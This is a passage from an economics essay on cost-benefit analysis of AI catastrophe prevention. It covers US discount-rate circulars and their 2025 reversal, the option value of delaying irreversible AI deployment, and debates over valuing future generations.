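Blomquist finds a near consensus on a main rate of about 3%, which seems to overstate the reviewers' agreement. Kenneth Gillingham recommended 2%, Kip Viscusi 2% with 3% as a second rate, and Romer something between 2% and 3%. OMB's final rate of 2.0% therefore moved towards the reviewers' recommendations, though it gave agencies one central rate when most reviewers wanted a range. None of the comments Blomquist quotes defends 7% as the main rate, and Gillingham advised against going back to 3% and 7%.

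On 31 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), which directed OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 one. The order gave no economic argument for the older rates. OMB carried it out on 12 February, according to its list of memoranda. These two dates explain why Cordes dates the change to January, while Febrizio and colleagues date it to February.

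The same order may be a bigger obstacle to an AI safety rule than any discount rate. It requires an agency to identify at least ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one, and to offset the new regulation's costs, however large its benefits. Regulations issued for national security are exempt.

### The legal dispute

Critics argue that the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act requires peer review of OMB's guidance and that OMB skipped it, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, a post by a group that monitors federal websites. Nearly ten months after the order, OMB had not asked for a peer review. When OMB (2023) announced the 2023 circular, it cited the Act as part of its legal authority and noted that outside experts had reviewed the draft.

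The government has two plausible replies. OMB had the 2003 text peer reviewed before first issuing it, so arguably it doesn't need another review. And Circular A-4 may not be the kind of rule that requires public comment. The advocacy group Public Citizen made the second argument in an earlier case, *Louisiana v. Biden*, on the ground that the circular doesn't have the force of law. But peer review and public comment are separate requirements, so winning on one wouldn't settle the other.

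National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Youth Challenge to Federal Regulatory Accounting Policies* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a broader constitutional challenge by children in California, who objected to how the EPA discounts benefits to the young.

The restored 2003 circular can also constrain the administration. An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation cites Cass Sunstein's point that the EPA's refusal to put a dollar value on cleaner air may violate the circular. The EPA does follow the circular's discount rates. EDGI found that in autumn 2025 the agency told users of COBRA, its air pollution calculator, to enter 3% and 7% by hand because the software still defaulted to 2%.

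### The rate for spending programmes

Most of the proposals in Shulman and Thornley's package are spending programmes, so Circular A-94 applies to them instead of A-4. Agencies must follow A-94 in analyses they send to OMB to support budgets and legislation, as OMB (2023) restated in a draft revision, but it is only a suggestion for internal planning.

A-94 went through the same reversal two months later. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025), a one-paragraph memo of 8 April 2025, revoked the 2023 version and brought back the 1992 version, whose standard rate for public investment is 7%. An agency seeking money for AI safety research would therefore use the rate in Shulman and Thornley's cautious case.

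Vought's March 2026 memo, *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94*, lists real rates from 1.1% for three years to 2.0% for thirty, for decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building. The memo expressly excludes regulations and public investment, so it could mislead anyone looking for a newer figure. As of late June 2026, OMB had listed no new version of Circular A-4. Under the revoked circular, OMB would have updated the 2% rate in 2026, according to its *Default Social Rate of Time Preference Estimates* (2023).

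### What the rate does to the package

The table shows the present value of the $1.27 trillion benefit after different delays. The last column gives the longest delay at which the discounted benefit still covers the $400 billion cost, calculated as log(1.27/0.4) / log(1 + r), where r is the discount rate.

| Discount rate | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | Longest delay that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
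| 2% | $1,151 billion | $1,042 billion | $855 billion | $701 billion | 58 years |
| 3% | $1,096 billion | $945 billion | $703 billion | $523 billion | 39 years |
| 7% | $906 billion | $646 billion | $328 billion | $167 billion | 17 years |

For a danger within ten years, the package passes the cost-benefit test at every rate. Lowering the discount rate from 7% to 2% multiplies the value of a benefit ten years away by 1.6, about the same effect as replacing the low VSL of $7 million with the Department of Transportation's central value. For a benefit five years away, the factor is 1.3. The choice between 2% and 7% would matter as much as the 22-fold disagreement about what safety spending achieves only if the benefit were about 65 years away.

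The discount rate can decide the result if the danger comes later, as Shulman and Thornley concede it may. If money spent now prevented a catastrophe in 2050, the benefit would be worth about $625 billion at a 3% rate and $250 billion at 7%. An agency that reported both rates, as the 2003 version of Circular A-4 requires for regulations, would have to report that the spending passes at 3% and fails at 7%.

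Assuming that the whole cost comes first and the whole benefit last may exaggerate the importance of discounting. If both were spread evenly over the same years, the ratio would be 3.2 at any discount rate.

### Should anyone discount lives?

The standard case for discounting future reductions in risk rests on valuing them by what living people would pay for them today. Those people can save, borrow and choose between present and future safety. Discounting the money they would pay in 2036 doesn't imply that anybody's life will be worth less then. A death in 2036 is still as bad for the person who dies as a death today, and Ramsey thought it indefensible to give later enjoyments less weight because they are later. This ethical objection has more force when the beneficiaries are people not yet born.

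Another defence of discounting is that, without it, a government could justify endless delay. If $1 million saves one life this year or next, and the money earns 3% in the meantime, waiting a year saves 1.03 lives. A government that counted all lives equally, whatever the date, would keep waiting. This paradox, which Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin described in 1983, depends on the same opportunity still existing next year, so it has little bearing on a catastrophe that could arrive first.

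Growth in the VSL offsets part of the discount rate. At the health department's 1.117% a year, it raises the package's ten-year benefit at 7% from $646 billion to $722 billion, and extends the longest delay that passes from 17 years to 20. In the Ramsey formula, if the VSL rises by ε% for each 1% rise in income, the effective rate for preventing deaths is approximately:

ρ + (η − ε) × g

When ε equals η, growth drops out of the discount rate and only ρ remains. Britain's Treasury reasons this way. The 2022 edition of its appraisal manual, the Green Book, sets a rate of 1.5% for effects on life and health, compared with 3.5% for other benefits. The package's ten-year benefit would be worth $1.09 trillion at 1.5% and $901 billion at 3.5%.

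Analysts who expect AI to make everyone rich need to keep η and ε consistent. With growth of 10% a year, a ρ of 1.5%, an η of 2 and an ε of 1, the effective rate would be 11.5% and the package would barely pass. But for the person with $2 million in the earlier example, who also has an η of 2, the VSL rises slightly faster than the square of wealth, so growth almost cancels out and the effective rate falls to about 1.5%. Taking η from a theoretical model and ε from studies of wages can produce a high rate that neither source supports.

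### Extinction risk and insurance

The 2022 Green Book sets Britain's rate of time preference at 1.5%, of which 1 percentage point covers the chance that a catastrophe will wipe out a policy's benefits. That allowance is reasonable for a railway, but for a programme meant to prevent an AI catastrophe, the analyst has already counted the danger as a probability. Including it in the discount rate as well would reduce the programme's estimated benefit because of the event it is meant to prevent. The rate should still include the risk of other disasters.

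A full percentage point for catastrophe risk is also high. It implies almost a 10% chance of catastrophe per decade, compared with Shulman and Thornley's 1.85% for AI, pandemics and nuclear war together. Removing that point from the discount rate would raise the present value of a benefit ten years away by about 10%, and of one thirty years away by about a third.

Investors accept a lower return on assets that pay out in hard times, for the same reason that people buy fire insurance although they lose money on average. Projects whose benefits rise with the economy, such as toll roads, warrant a higher discount rate. William Pizer, one of the nine reviewers, suggested adding about 1 percentage point to a risk-free rate of 2% for a typical project, and using 2% and 4.5% as alternatives. A programme that works as insurance could instead warrant a rate below the risk-free one. At 1%, the package's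 ten-year benefit would be worth $1.15 trillion, compared with $945 billion at Pizer's 3%.

Pandemic preparation fits the insurance argument well, because a severe pandemic would leave survivors poorer. The argument applies less clearly to AI safety. The most dangerous AI may appear after AI has already made people much richer, so the programme would matter most in good economic times. Extinction would also leave no survivors to whom an extra dollar would be valuable. It seems safer to test rates above and below the risk-free rate than to assume a rate near zero for all catastrophe prevention.

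### What expected AI should do to interest rates

If people expected AI to transform the economy or kill everyone, interest rates should already reflect it. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that both expectations push rates up. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Adding a yearly extinction risk h to the Ramsey formula gives approximately:

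r = ρ + h + η × g

With an η of 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% adds 8 percentage points to the rate. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years adds only about 1 percentage point, so interest rates are a much better guide to expected growth than to extinction risk. Chow and colleagues also find that real interest rates have tended to be higher when people expected faster growth. They infer from low long-term rates that markets did not expect transformative AI soon.

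OMB's forecasts for 2026 imply much the same. They put the real interest rate at 1.6% on ten-year government bonds and 2.0% on twenty-year ones, so the average rate for the second decade is about 2.4%. If investors were sure that 10% growth would begin in 2036, the formula would give a second-decade rate closer to 10%. But these are the administration's own forecasts, and they could be wrong about AI in the same way as everyone else's.

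Bond prices are weak evidence about catastrophe for other reasons too. An investor who correctly predicts extinction won't have time to enjoy the profit, so they can gain only by borrowing and spending more beforehand. People who fear losing their jobs to AI may save more, which lowers interest rates. Heavy borrowing by governments or companies building data centres raises rates, whatever anyone believes about extinction.

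If fear of AI raised interest rates, agencies that estimate the consumption discount rate from government bonds would discount safety programmes more heavily as the danger grew. A 10% risk of extinction over a decade would add about one percentage point to the annual rate, lowering the estimated value of a benefit ten years away by about a tenth. Agencies would have to subtract that increase before using the rate to value a reduction in the same risk.

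## What is it worth to wait and learn before an irreversible step?

Discounting counts against delay, but delay also has a benefit if people will know more next year and the step can't be reversed. Extinction is irreversible, and so is the release of an AI system's files once thousands of people have downloaded them. A company can still withdraw a system that it offers only through its website.

Economists first worked out what waiting is worth in decisions about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered a wilderness that a government can preserve now and develop later, but can't restore once it is developed. Claude Henry published the same idea the same year. Michael Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) then separated the value of waiting from the value of the information itself.

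### A two-period example

Suppose an AI system would yield 10 units of money in each of two periods, with no discounting. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case deploying it would cause an irreversible loss of 150 units.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Deploy now | 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 5 |
| Wait one period and learn nothing | 0 |
| Wait one period and learn the truth | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

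If the developer waits but learns nothing, deploying in the second period would bring in 10 against an expected loss of 15. The developer would therefore never deploy, and waiting would be worth 0. An analyst who left out learning would compare that 0 with the 5 from deploying now and recommend deploying now. With learning, waiting is worth 9, so it is better than deploying now.

Quasi-option value is the amount that learning adds to the value of waiting, here 9 − 0 = 9. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) describes it as a shadow tax on the irreversible step. An analyst who ignores learning can still reach the right answer by subtracting 9 from the value of deployment, which lowers it from 5 to −4, below the 0 that waiting is worth without learning.

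The value of information is how much learning raises the expected value of the decision as a whole. Without the information the developer would deploy now and expect 5, and with it the developer would wait and expect 9. The information is therefore worth 4, which is the most anyone should pay for a test. In a yes-or-no choice like this one, the value of information can't exceed the quasi-option value.

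Waiting is worthwhile only because deployment can't be reversed. If the developer could deploy, discover the danger and switch the system off before it did any harm, deploying now would be worth 10 + 9 = 19, and there would be no reason to wait.

Economists don't all use the same definition. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its manual on cost-benefit analysis, prefers to define it as the gain from waiting (4 in this example) over the best choice available today. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, similarly distinguishes the value of learning for someone who has already chosen to preserve from the "option value" used in finance, which is the net value of preserving.

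A positive quasi-option value doesn't always mean that waiting is best. Fisher and Hanemann wrote their paper to correct an economist who had confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of preserving. In the example, if the chance of danger is 5%, deploying now is worth 12.5. Waiting is worth 9.5 with learning and 2.5 without it, so quasi-option value is still 7. But the developer should deploy at once, so the information is worth nothing. Waiting becomes the better choice once the chance of danger passes about 7%, or 0.1% if the loss is 10,000 instead of 150.

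### Tests that miss some dangers

A real test would miss some dangerous systems. Each one it misses causes a loss of 150 but still yields 10 in the second period, for a net loss of 140. If the test raises no false alarms and catches a share c of dangerous systems, waiting is worth:

9 − 0.1 × (1 − c) × 140 = 9 − 14 × (1 − c)

| Share caught | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | Wait |
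| 90% | 7.6 | Wait |
| 71% | 5 | Equal |
| 50% | 2 | Deploy now |
| 36% or less | 0 | Deploy now |

Waiting is therefore better only if the test catches at least about 71% of dangerous systems. False alarms do much less damage, because rejecting a safe system loses only the 10 it would have yielded. Waiting would still be better with a test that caught every dangerous system but wrongly rejected up to 44% of safe ones. Nobody knows what share of dangerous systems present AI tests catch, because nobody has a collection of catastrophic systems to try them on.

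### When waiting is the mistake

The reasoning for delaying an AI system can also justify delaying safety spending, because that money can't be recovered either. Suppose a programme costs 6 and would prevent a loss of 100 that has a 10% chance of happening. Starting now is worth 0.1 × 100 − 6 = 4. If the government could find out next year whether the danger is real, and pay only if it is, waiting would be worth 0.1 × (100 − 6) = 9.4.

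Starting at once becomes the better choice again if a late start is much less effective. In this example, that happens if a year's delay would cut the programme's effect by more than 54%. The OECD finds the same conflict in climate policy, where both the cost of cutting emissions and the warming are irreversible, so an analyst has to include the damage that builds up during the delay.

Waiting doesn't always produce useful information. The OECD advises that waiting brings no gain if more information can't reduce the uncertainty. In Gan's model of risk ceilings, a pause during which safety knowledge doesn't grow at all makes catastrophe more likely, because the existing system stays in use for longer.

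The case for some development is stronger when only development can provide the information. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill to discover how much is there. They thought this was rarely true of environmental harm, which scientists can usually study without developing the site.

AI developers can study some dangers in a laboratory, but others may appear only when millions of people use a system. In that case, a small trial may be the best choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of firms adopting AI, compares full deployment, waiting and a pilot. The pilot costs a limited sum, and the firm learns things about its own operations that it can't learn by waiting and can still back out.

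When the risk is a catastrophe, the value of a trial depends on whether a smaller trial would do less harm. If the developer in the example deploys to 5% of customers and learns the truth, the trial yields 0.5, carries an expected loss of 0.75, and leads to the same 9 in the second period, for a total of 8.75. But if a single copy can cause the whole loss of 150, the expected loss rises to 15 and the total falls to 0.5 − 15 + 9 = −5.5, so the developer would do better never to deploy.

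### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector uses an old technology until it switches to a new one that improves faster. A disaster occurs if the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. Some of the sectors that have switched then can't switch back, and the damage they do is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

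Society learns only by watching. The longer it goes without a disaster, the less likely it is that one will ever come. If the disaster would arrive at a rate of λ a year, the odds that there will be one shrink by a factor of e^(−λt) after t quiet years. When the two technologies suit a sector equally well, it should switch once:

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the outputs of the new and old technologies, so the left side is the extra output this year. On the right, μλη is the chance of a disaster this year that leaves the sector stuck, where μ is the current belief that a disaster will come and η is the chance of being unable to switch back. The terms in brackets are the present value of what the sector would then lose. ρ is the discount rate, g_N and g_O are the growth rates, and δ is the damage as a multiple of the sector's output.

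In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance of a disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. The damage is one to five times output, and half of the affected sectors cannot switch back to the old technology. The old technology grows by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. With these values, the rule gives the following paths.

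| Years without a disaster | Belief that one will come | Sectors switched, new technology grows 2.6% | Sectors switched, new technology grows 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | none | none |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | all | all |

The best path for adoption is slow at first and then accelerates. After the first few decades, society should adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly. Faster growth makes the eventual damage larger and a short delay less important, because most of the benefits lie far in the future. In sectors where the damage would be small compared with output, faster growth instead favors faster adoption.

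Private companies ignore part of the damage they would do to others, so they adopt the technology too early. A tax that differs by sector could correct this. When regulators can't set one, they can still improve matters by letting low-risk sectors choose freely and banning the technology in dangerous sectors until a later date.

The model has several limits when applied to AI catastrophe. It works only if the discount rate exceeds the growth rate of the new technology, so it can't be used with a 4% discount rate and 10% growth. It measures damage as lost output and leaves out deaths. It also assumes that learning depends only on the passage of time, although Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might teach people more or add to the danger. The hardest assumption to accept is that a year without a catastrophe is evidence of safety. If only much more capable systems could cause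 a catastrophe, people would learn little about the danger from 20 safe years with weaker ones.

### Speed limits and pauses

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo 2026) models learning both by using a technology and by waiting. The regulator in the model doesn't know what the company is learning or how far the company's interests differ from everyone else's. The policy with the best guaranteed result is a cap on how far the company can expand the technology in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. Expanding slowly keeps open the option of halting later. The paper also shows that the cap is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon halfway. These results are theorems without numerical estimates, so they support expanding in steps but don't show how much the option to halt is worth.

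Gan does attach numbers, but to a different benefit of waiting. The time buys safety research that makes later systems less dangerous, whereas quasi-option value comes from finding out whether they are dangerous in the first place. In Gan's model, a month's pause lowers the total danger if:

m × A > w

A is the remaining danger, m is the fraction of it that a month's research removes, and w is the danger from running the present system for another month. A and w are measured in accumulated hazard, H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At the start of the 18-month scenario described earlier, m is about 0.086 and A is 1.386, so a month's pause removes about 0.119 of hazard and adds only 0.002. By month 16, a pause adds more hazard than it removes, because the present system is already dangerous and there is little remaining danger for research to reduce.

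A 12-month pause at the start, with research chips moved to safety work, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Starting the pause later helps only if stronger systems both make safety research more productive and make early findings out of date. If productivity triples and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start is just after month 9, which leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for starting immediately. All of these figures depend on the scenario's assumptions, including the 75% risk without a pause.

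In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) is more willing to take the risk. He counts only people now alive and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. On that view, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. But according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best plan under many assumptions is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. That pause would come just before the irreversible step, when there is a finished system to examine.

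Competition limits how long anyone can wait. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a rival six months behind overtakes a leader that pauses alone for about 12 months. That number is close to an assumption, since the model is fitted to a 12-month catch-up time. But whatever the exact number, a country that loses the lead while pausing no longer controls the decision it was waiting to make.

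### Paying for the ability to stop

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 allows agencies to consider postponing a rule for further study as an alternative. They can count the option to delay as a benefit when waiting would reduce uncertainty and some costs are irreversible, but they must also count any harm that occurs in the meantime.

The main estimates of AI safety spending leave out the value of waiting to learn. Shulman and Thornley compare paying for their whole package at the start with not paying for it, and Jones chooses one level of spending for the entire period. Jones's earlier paper on AI and growth also leaves out learning, as Acemoglu and Lensman point out. Fisher and Hanemann describe the underlying habit of replacing each uncertain quantity with its average before choosing. This gives the wrong answer when officials could wait to choose until the uncertainty is resolved.

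Shulman and Thornley's package could be worth much more if the government funded it in stages and could stop if the measures didn't work. In the cautious case, the package costs $400 billion and returns $646 billion, a gain of $246 billion. Suppose the measures are equally likely to work twice as well as that or not at all, so the expected benefit is still $646 billion. The government spends $40 billion a year and learns after two years whether they work. If they don't, it stops and saves the remaining $320 billion. The expected cost falls to $240 billion, so the expected gain rises to $406 billion and the benefit-cost ratio rises from 1.6 to 2.7.

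Two years is an optimistic estimate of how long it would take to learn whether some of the measures work. Engineers could soon find out whether a wastewater network detects known viruses, but researchers can't fully test a safety method on AI systems that don't exist yet.

Studies in other fields have not found a consistent size for quasi-option value. The OECD cites work on Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to other countries. In a small survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value people placed on waiting a year to learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. Both the OECD and Fisher and Hanemann warn against treating quasi-option value as a separate benefit, because an analyst who has already modelled the choice to wait would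 then count it twice.

Government spending on evaluations buys information, which is valuable only if somebody can act on it. In the two-period example, suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous systems, but the government may not be able to stop all of those. Waiting for the test is better than deploying now only if the product of the two rates is at least 71%. If the government can stop every system the test catches, the test is worth 2.6. If it can stop 80% of them, the product is 72% and waiting is barely worthwhile. If it can stop only 75%, the product is 67.5%, so deploying now is better and the test is worth nothing. A budget that pays for evaluators but not for monitoring, legal authority and a practical way to halt a system could therefore waste most of its money.

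A company may have no reason to pay for the test. If it would bear only 50 of the 150 loss, deploying now is worth 20 − 5 = 15 to the company, compared with 9 for waiting. It would choose to wait only if it expected to bear at least 110 of the loss. Because the company would not bear the full loss, a government has reason to pay for the test and to have the power to enforce the result.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should make radical efforts now to keep their options open. They think the case is overwhelming for anyone who believes transformative AI is possible. Governments that act too early may stifle innovation or lock in bad rules, while those that act too late may no longer be able to do much. The argument is strongest for capacity that is cheap and slow to build, such as trained evaluators or a system for reporting incidents. The money spent on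 these can't be recovered, but it is small compared with the possible losses from starting late. The argument is weaker for a programme costing hundreds of billions of dollars, where waiting for better information could save a great deal.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that rules applied after harm occurs, particularly liability, outperform advance restrictions in many cases. Liability lets society learn from using a technology and then make companies pay for the harm they caused. This argument is good when harms are small and spread over time, but no company could compensate the families of 189 million people killed in a catastrophe, and nobody could enforce liability after an extinction.

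## Is willingness to pay the right standard, and what about future generations?

Most of the estimates so far value safety by what people alive today would pay to protect themselves. Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born, which some philosophers consider the worst thing about it. Shulman and Thornley still want governments to keep using the ordinary method, mainly for political reasons. They address this advice to longtermists, people particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well.

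### The argument from democratic acceptability

The argument has four premises:

1. If it would be an overwhelming moral loss for future generations never to exist, governments should impose extreme costs on people now alive for even tiny cuts in the risk of extinction.
2. Voters would reject those costs, so no democratic government could adopt such a policy and keep it.
3. Voters would accept a policy of funding every measure that passes a cost-benefit test, because it rarely asks them to pay much more than is in their own interest.
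4. The cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

Shulman and Thornley conclude that longtermists should campaign for the cost-benefit policy and nothing more ambitious.

The extreme costs come from counting the lives of future people. Suppose a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million then saves a million expected lives. At $14.2 million per statistical life, that is worth $14.2 trillion, nearly half a year's American GDP. A government that reasoned this way might pay researchers large salaries to stay out of slightly risky fields, or build colonies whose residents live permanently isolated and train to rebuild civilisation. To fund this, it would need to raise taxes and cut spending on Social Security, medical care, parks and sport.

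The vast estimates of future lives saved depend on humanity becoming much safer later. Ord puts the total existential risk this century at one in six. If every later century were as dangerous, humanity could expect to last five more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk would add one. With 8 billion people alive at any time, each living 80 years, a century holds about 10 billion lives. On these assumptions, the one-in-a-million cut would save about 60,000 future lives instead of a million.

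Voters would surely reject the colonies, but governments do spend something on future generations. For example, they plan how to store nuclear waste for hundreds of years. In an online discussion of his paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on future generations than on amenities for people alive today, and leave later taxpayers with large debts.

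### Ord's objections

Commenting on a draft posted online, Ord was sympathetic to the idea that concern for living people justifies substantial spending, but he strongly rejected any suggestion that appealing to the interests of future people is undemocratic. He argued that voters elect representatives to act on their ideals as well as their interests, and that people admire leaders who moved ahead of public opinion, as in the ending of slavery.

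Thornley replied that he had no objection to advocacy, but thought it wrong as well as impractical for governments to go far beyond what the present generation is willing to give. Ord gave the counterexample of a safety policy that costs $10 million and saves a tenth of a life on average. At $100 million per life, it is poor value, but he wouldn't call it undemocratic. Thornley agreed, and said the problem arises when a policy exceeds willingness to pay by both a large factor and a large absolute amount. That leaves governments some room to spend more on AI safety than a cost-benefit test allows, since a $10 billion programme spread over a decade costs each American about $3 a year.

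Ord also denied that concern for the future must lead to extreme sacrifice. Someone might see the generations as partners, as Edmund Burke did, and not want theirs to be the one that breaks a chain of 10,000. Someone else might value future people as much as present people and still limit what a government may force on anyone. Ord's long-term target for spending on existential risk was perhaps 1% of world income. Thornley answered that a government can't use such views to decide how much $1 billion must lower the risk to be worth spending. He has a point, because the idea of a chain of generations gives no reason to choose 1% over 0.1% or 5%.

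Finally, Ord doubted how well cost-benefit analysis persuades people. He wrote that it may sway civil servants but bores or repels many voters and politicians. Thornley replied that the analysis only has to settle which measures deserve funding, and that advocates can use longtermist arguments to get those measures funded. Ord thought this left little disagreement between them.

### Would the cost-benefit policy achieve almost as much?

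Shulman and Thornley expect the best measures against AI and pandemics to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but they also expect each measure to leave less risk for the next one to remove. In their illustration, there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and a monitoring network would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. Either measure alone would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the other would remove only 0.25 more.

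This illustration only modestly supports the "almost as much" claim. If one measure passed the test and the other failed, the cost-benefit policy would remove 0.5 points and the longtermist policy 0.75, so the former would achieve two-thirds as much. Shulman and Thornley think measures that fail the test are much less effective than those that pass, but they don't estimate the difference.

The claim is more plausible if safety spending is very effective. When a package returns 20 times its cost, as in their less cautious case, governments can buy a great deal of safety before the next measure fails the cost-benefit test. Jones's central case counts against the claim. With all ten years of cost included, a cost-benefit policy that counts only living people would spend nothing and leave the risk at 1%. If concern for future generations made survival ten times as valuable, the government should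 spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

Ord raised a similar problem for smaller countries. Britain has a fifth of the US population and a VSL of about £2 million, so he estimated that it would get only one twenty-fifth of the US benefit. The fraction is closer to one fourteenth, because he compared Britain's VSL with the central US estimate, while the $646 billion benefit uses the low US estimate. Even so, if Britain paid for the whole package, it would get only about 11 cents of benefit per dollar spent.

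Thornley replied that countries could share the cost, and Ord answered that such agreements are notoriously hard to achieve. Thornley agreed, but took some hope from Sunstein's account of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In that case, acting was worthwhile for the United States even alone, and more so with partners. Britain, by contrast, would lose money by acting first on a package to prevent AI catastrophe.

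A government that counted future people would also choose different measures. It would care less about nuclear war, because Ord puts the chance of a full-scale war this century at 5% but the existential risk from such a war at 0.1%. Moving the package's $10 billion for nuclear measures to AI would double the AI budget. The government would also build refuges, large shelters where a few people could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation.

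### Paying for posterity

Refuges usually fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Suppose one would save 10,000 people in a catastrophe that has a 1% chance of happening this decade. It would prevent 100 deaths in expectation, a benefit worth $1.4 billion before discounting. But everyone born afterwards might owe their existence to those 10,000 survivors.

Shulman and Thornley would have governments fund refuges up to the amount living people are willing to give for posterity, which they call altruistic willingness to pay. If Americans would give $5 a year on average, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year, which they consider enough to build extensive refuges. (A refuge would probably help more in a pandemic than against a hostile AI system that could look for the survivors.)

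The principle comes from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue that people suffer a loss when a policy violates their moral commitments, and that agencies should count that loss. The Justice Department has already done so, considering what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do, and what Americans would pay to prevent rape in prisons.

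The EPA has raised a difficulty with counting people's concern for others as a benefit. Someone who cares about a neighbour cares about her tax bill as well as her safety, so an analyst who counts only the concern for her safety will overstate the benefit. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations won't have to pay for the refuges. That is true if the government funds them from current taxes, but if it borrows, later taxpayers will pay part of the cost.

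The $5 is an assumption, and a survey could produce a far larger number. The median American in the survey by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues would spend 11% of global income on reducing extinction risk. If the US government spent that share of its own GDP, it would spend more than $3 trillion a year, so the policy meant to be modest would also spend too much. Asking people to vote on a specific tax would give better evidence than either figure.

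Shulman and Thornley also want longtermists to commit themselves to this limit, in private as well as in public. They fear that other citizens will otherwise suspect longtermists of wanting to burden the present generation and will shut them out of politics. Such a promise is hard to verify, but officials can check whether a particular proposal stays within the limit. Shulman and Thornley warn against counting future people in a measure's benefits and then comparing the result with a threshold meant for living people, and they cite Matheny's asteroid paper as an example.

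### Wealth, consent and voting

Other critics reject the method even for ordinary regulation. *Pricing the Priceless* (Heinzerling and Ackerman 2002) argues that its flaws are built in. Heinzerling and Ackerman say that if a life is beyond price, so is a millionth of its value, and that calling the life "statistical" doesn't change this. Defenders such as Viscusi, whose wage studies support many official values, point out that people accept small risks for money every day. Their reply is convincing for budgets, because a government that put an infinite value on avoiding every small risk couldn't choose which of two risks to reduce.

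Richer people will pay more for the same safety, so the method could favour them. US agencies avoid this within the country by using one average VSL for everyone, but who pays still matters. In Shulman and Thornley's cautious case, the package is worth about $1,960 to the average American and costs about $1,210. Someone with a quarter of the average income might value it at about $850, if the VSL rises by 0.6% for each 1% rise in income. An equal tax of $1,210 would leave that person worse off, but a tax proportional to income would cost them about $300.

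Consent is harder to include. Heinzerling and Ackerman note that a day of skiing, a day of construction work and drinking about 20 litres of water with 50 parts per billion of arsenic all carry roughly the same risk of death. Most people would want the government to deal with the water first, because nobody agreed to drink arsenic. The danger from AI is more like the water. An analyst can use a higher VSL or ask what compensation people would demand to accept the risk, and either would justify more safety spending. But the lack of consent may also be a reason to make companies reduce the danger themselves, instead of asking what the potential victims would pay.

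The same critics argue that buying is different from voting. The philosopher Mark Sagoff found that his students opposed a ski resort in a nearby wilderness but would go skiing there if someone built it. The economist Amartya Sen argues that what a person would pay towards a large public project should depend on what others pay. Giving $1,210 for AI safety achieves almost nothing if only one American does it, but can fund the whole package if 330 million do. Wage studies measure what workers want in return for risking their own safety, not how they would vote on a shared programme. Legislators therefore have good reason to treat a benefit-cost ratio as evidence and still debate the spending.

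### When the probabilities are guesses

Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) says cost-benefit analysis works best when analysts can estimate probabilities with reasonable confidence. Decision theorists have no agreed method for catastrophes whose probabilities they can't estimate, and the post calls the official US guidance vague.

That guidance is the 2003 version of Circular A-4. OMB says it requires formal probability analysis for rules with an economic effect of more than $1 billion. When the science is too uncertain for that, agencies may present separate scenarios without estimating their probabilities. The circular also recommends break-even analysis as one aid to judgement. Sunstein would go further and let the break-even figure decide nearly every case in which agencies can't quantify all the costs and benefits. For AI, that would put too much weight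 on whether a tiny reduction in risk sounds achievable.

A range of results can still guide a decision. Suppose a $10 billion AI programme lowers risk either at the average rate of Shulman and Thornley's package or at the much lower rate on Jones's curve. With a VSL of $14.2 million and a 7% discount rate, its benefit is about $34 billion at the higher rate and $1.5 billion at the lower, for a net gain of about $24 billion or a net loss of about $8.5 billion. The programme is worth funding if the higher rate has more than about a 26% chance of being right, so an official can decide without knowing the exact probability.

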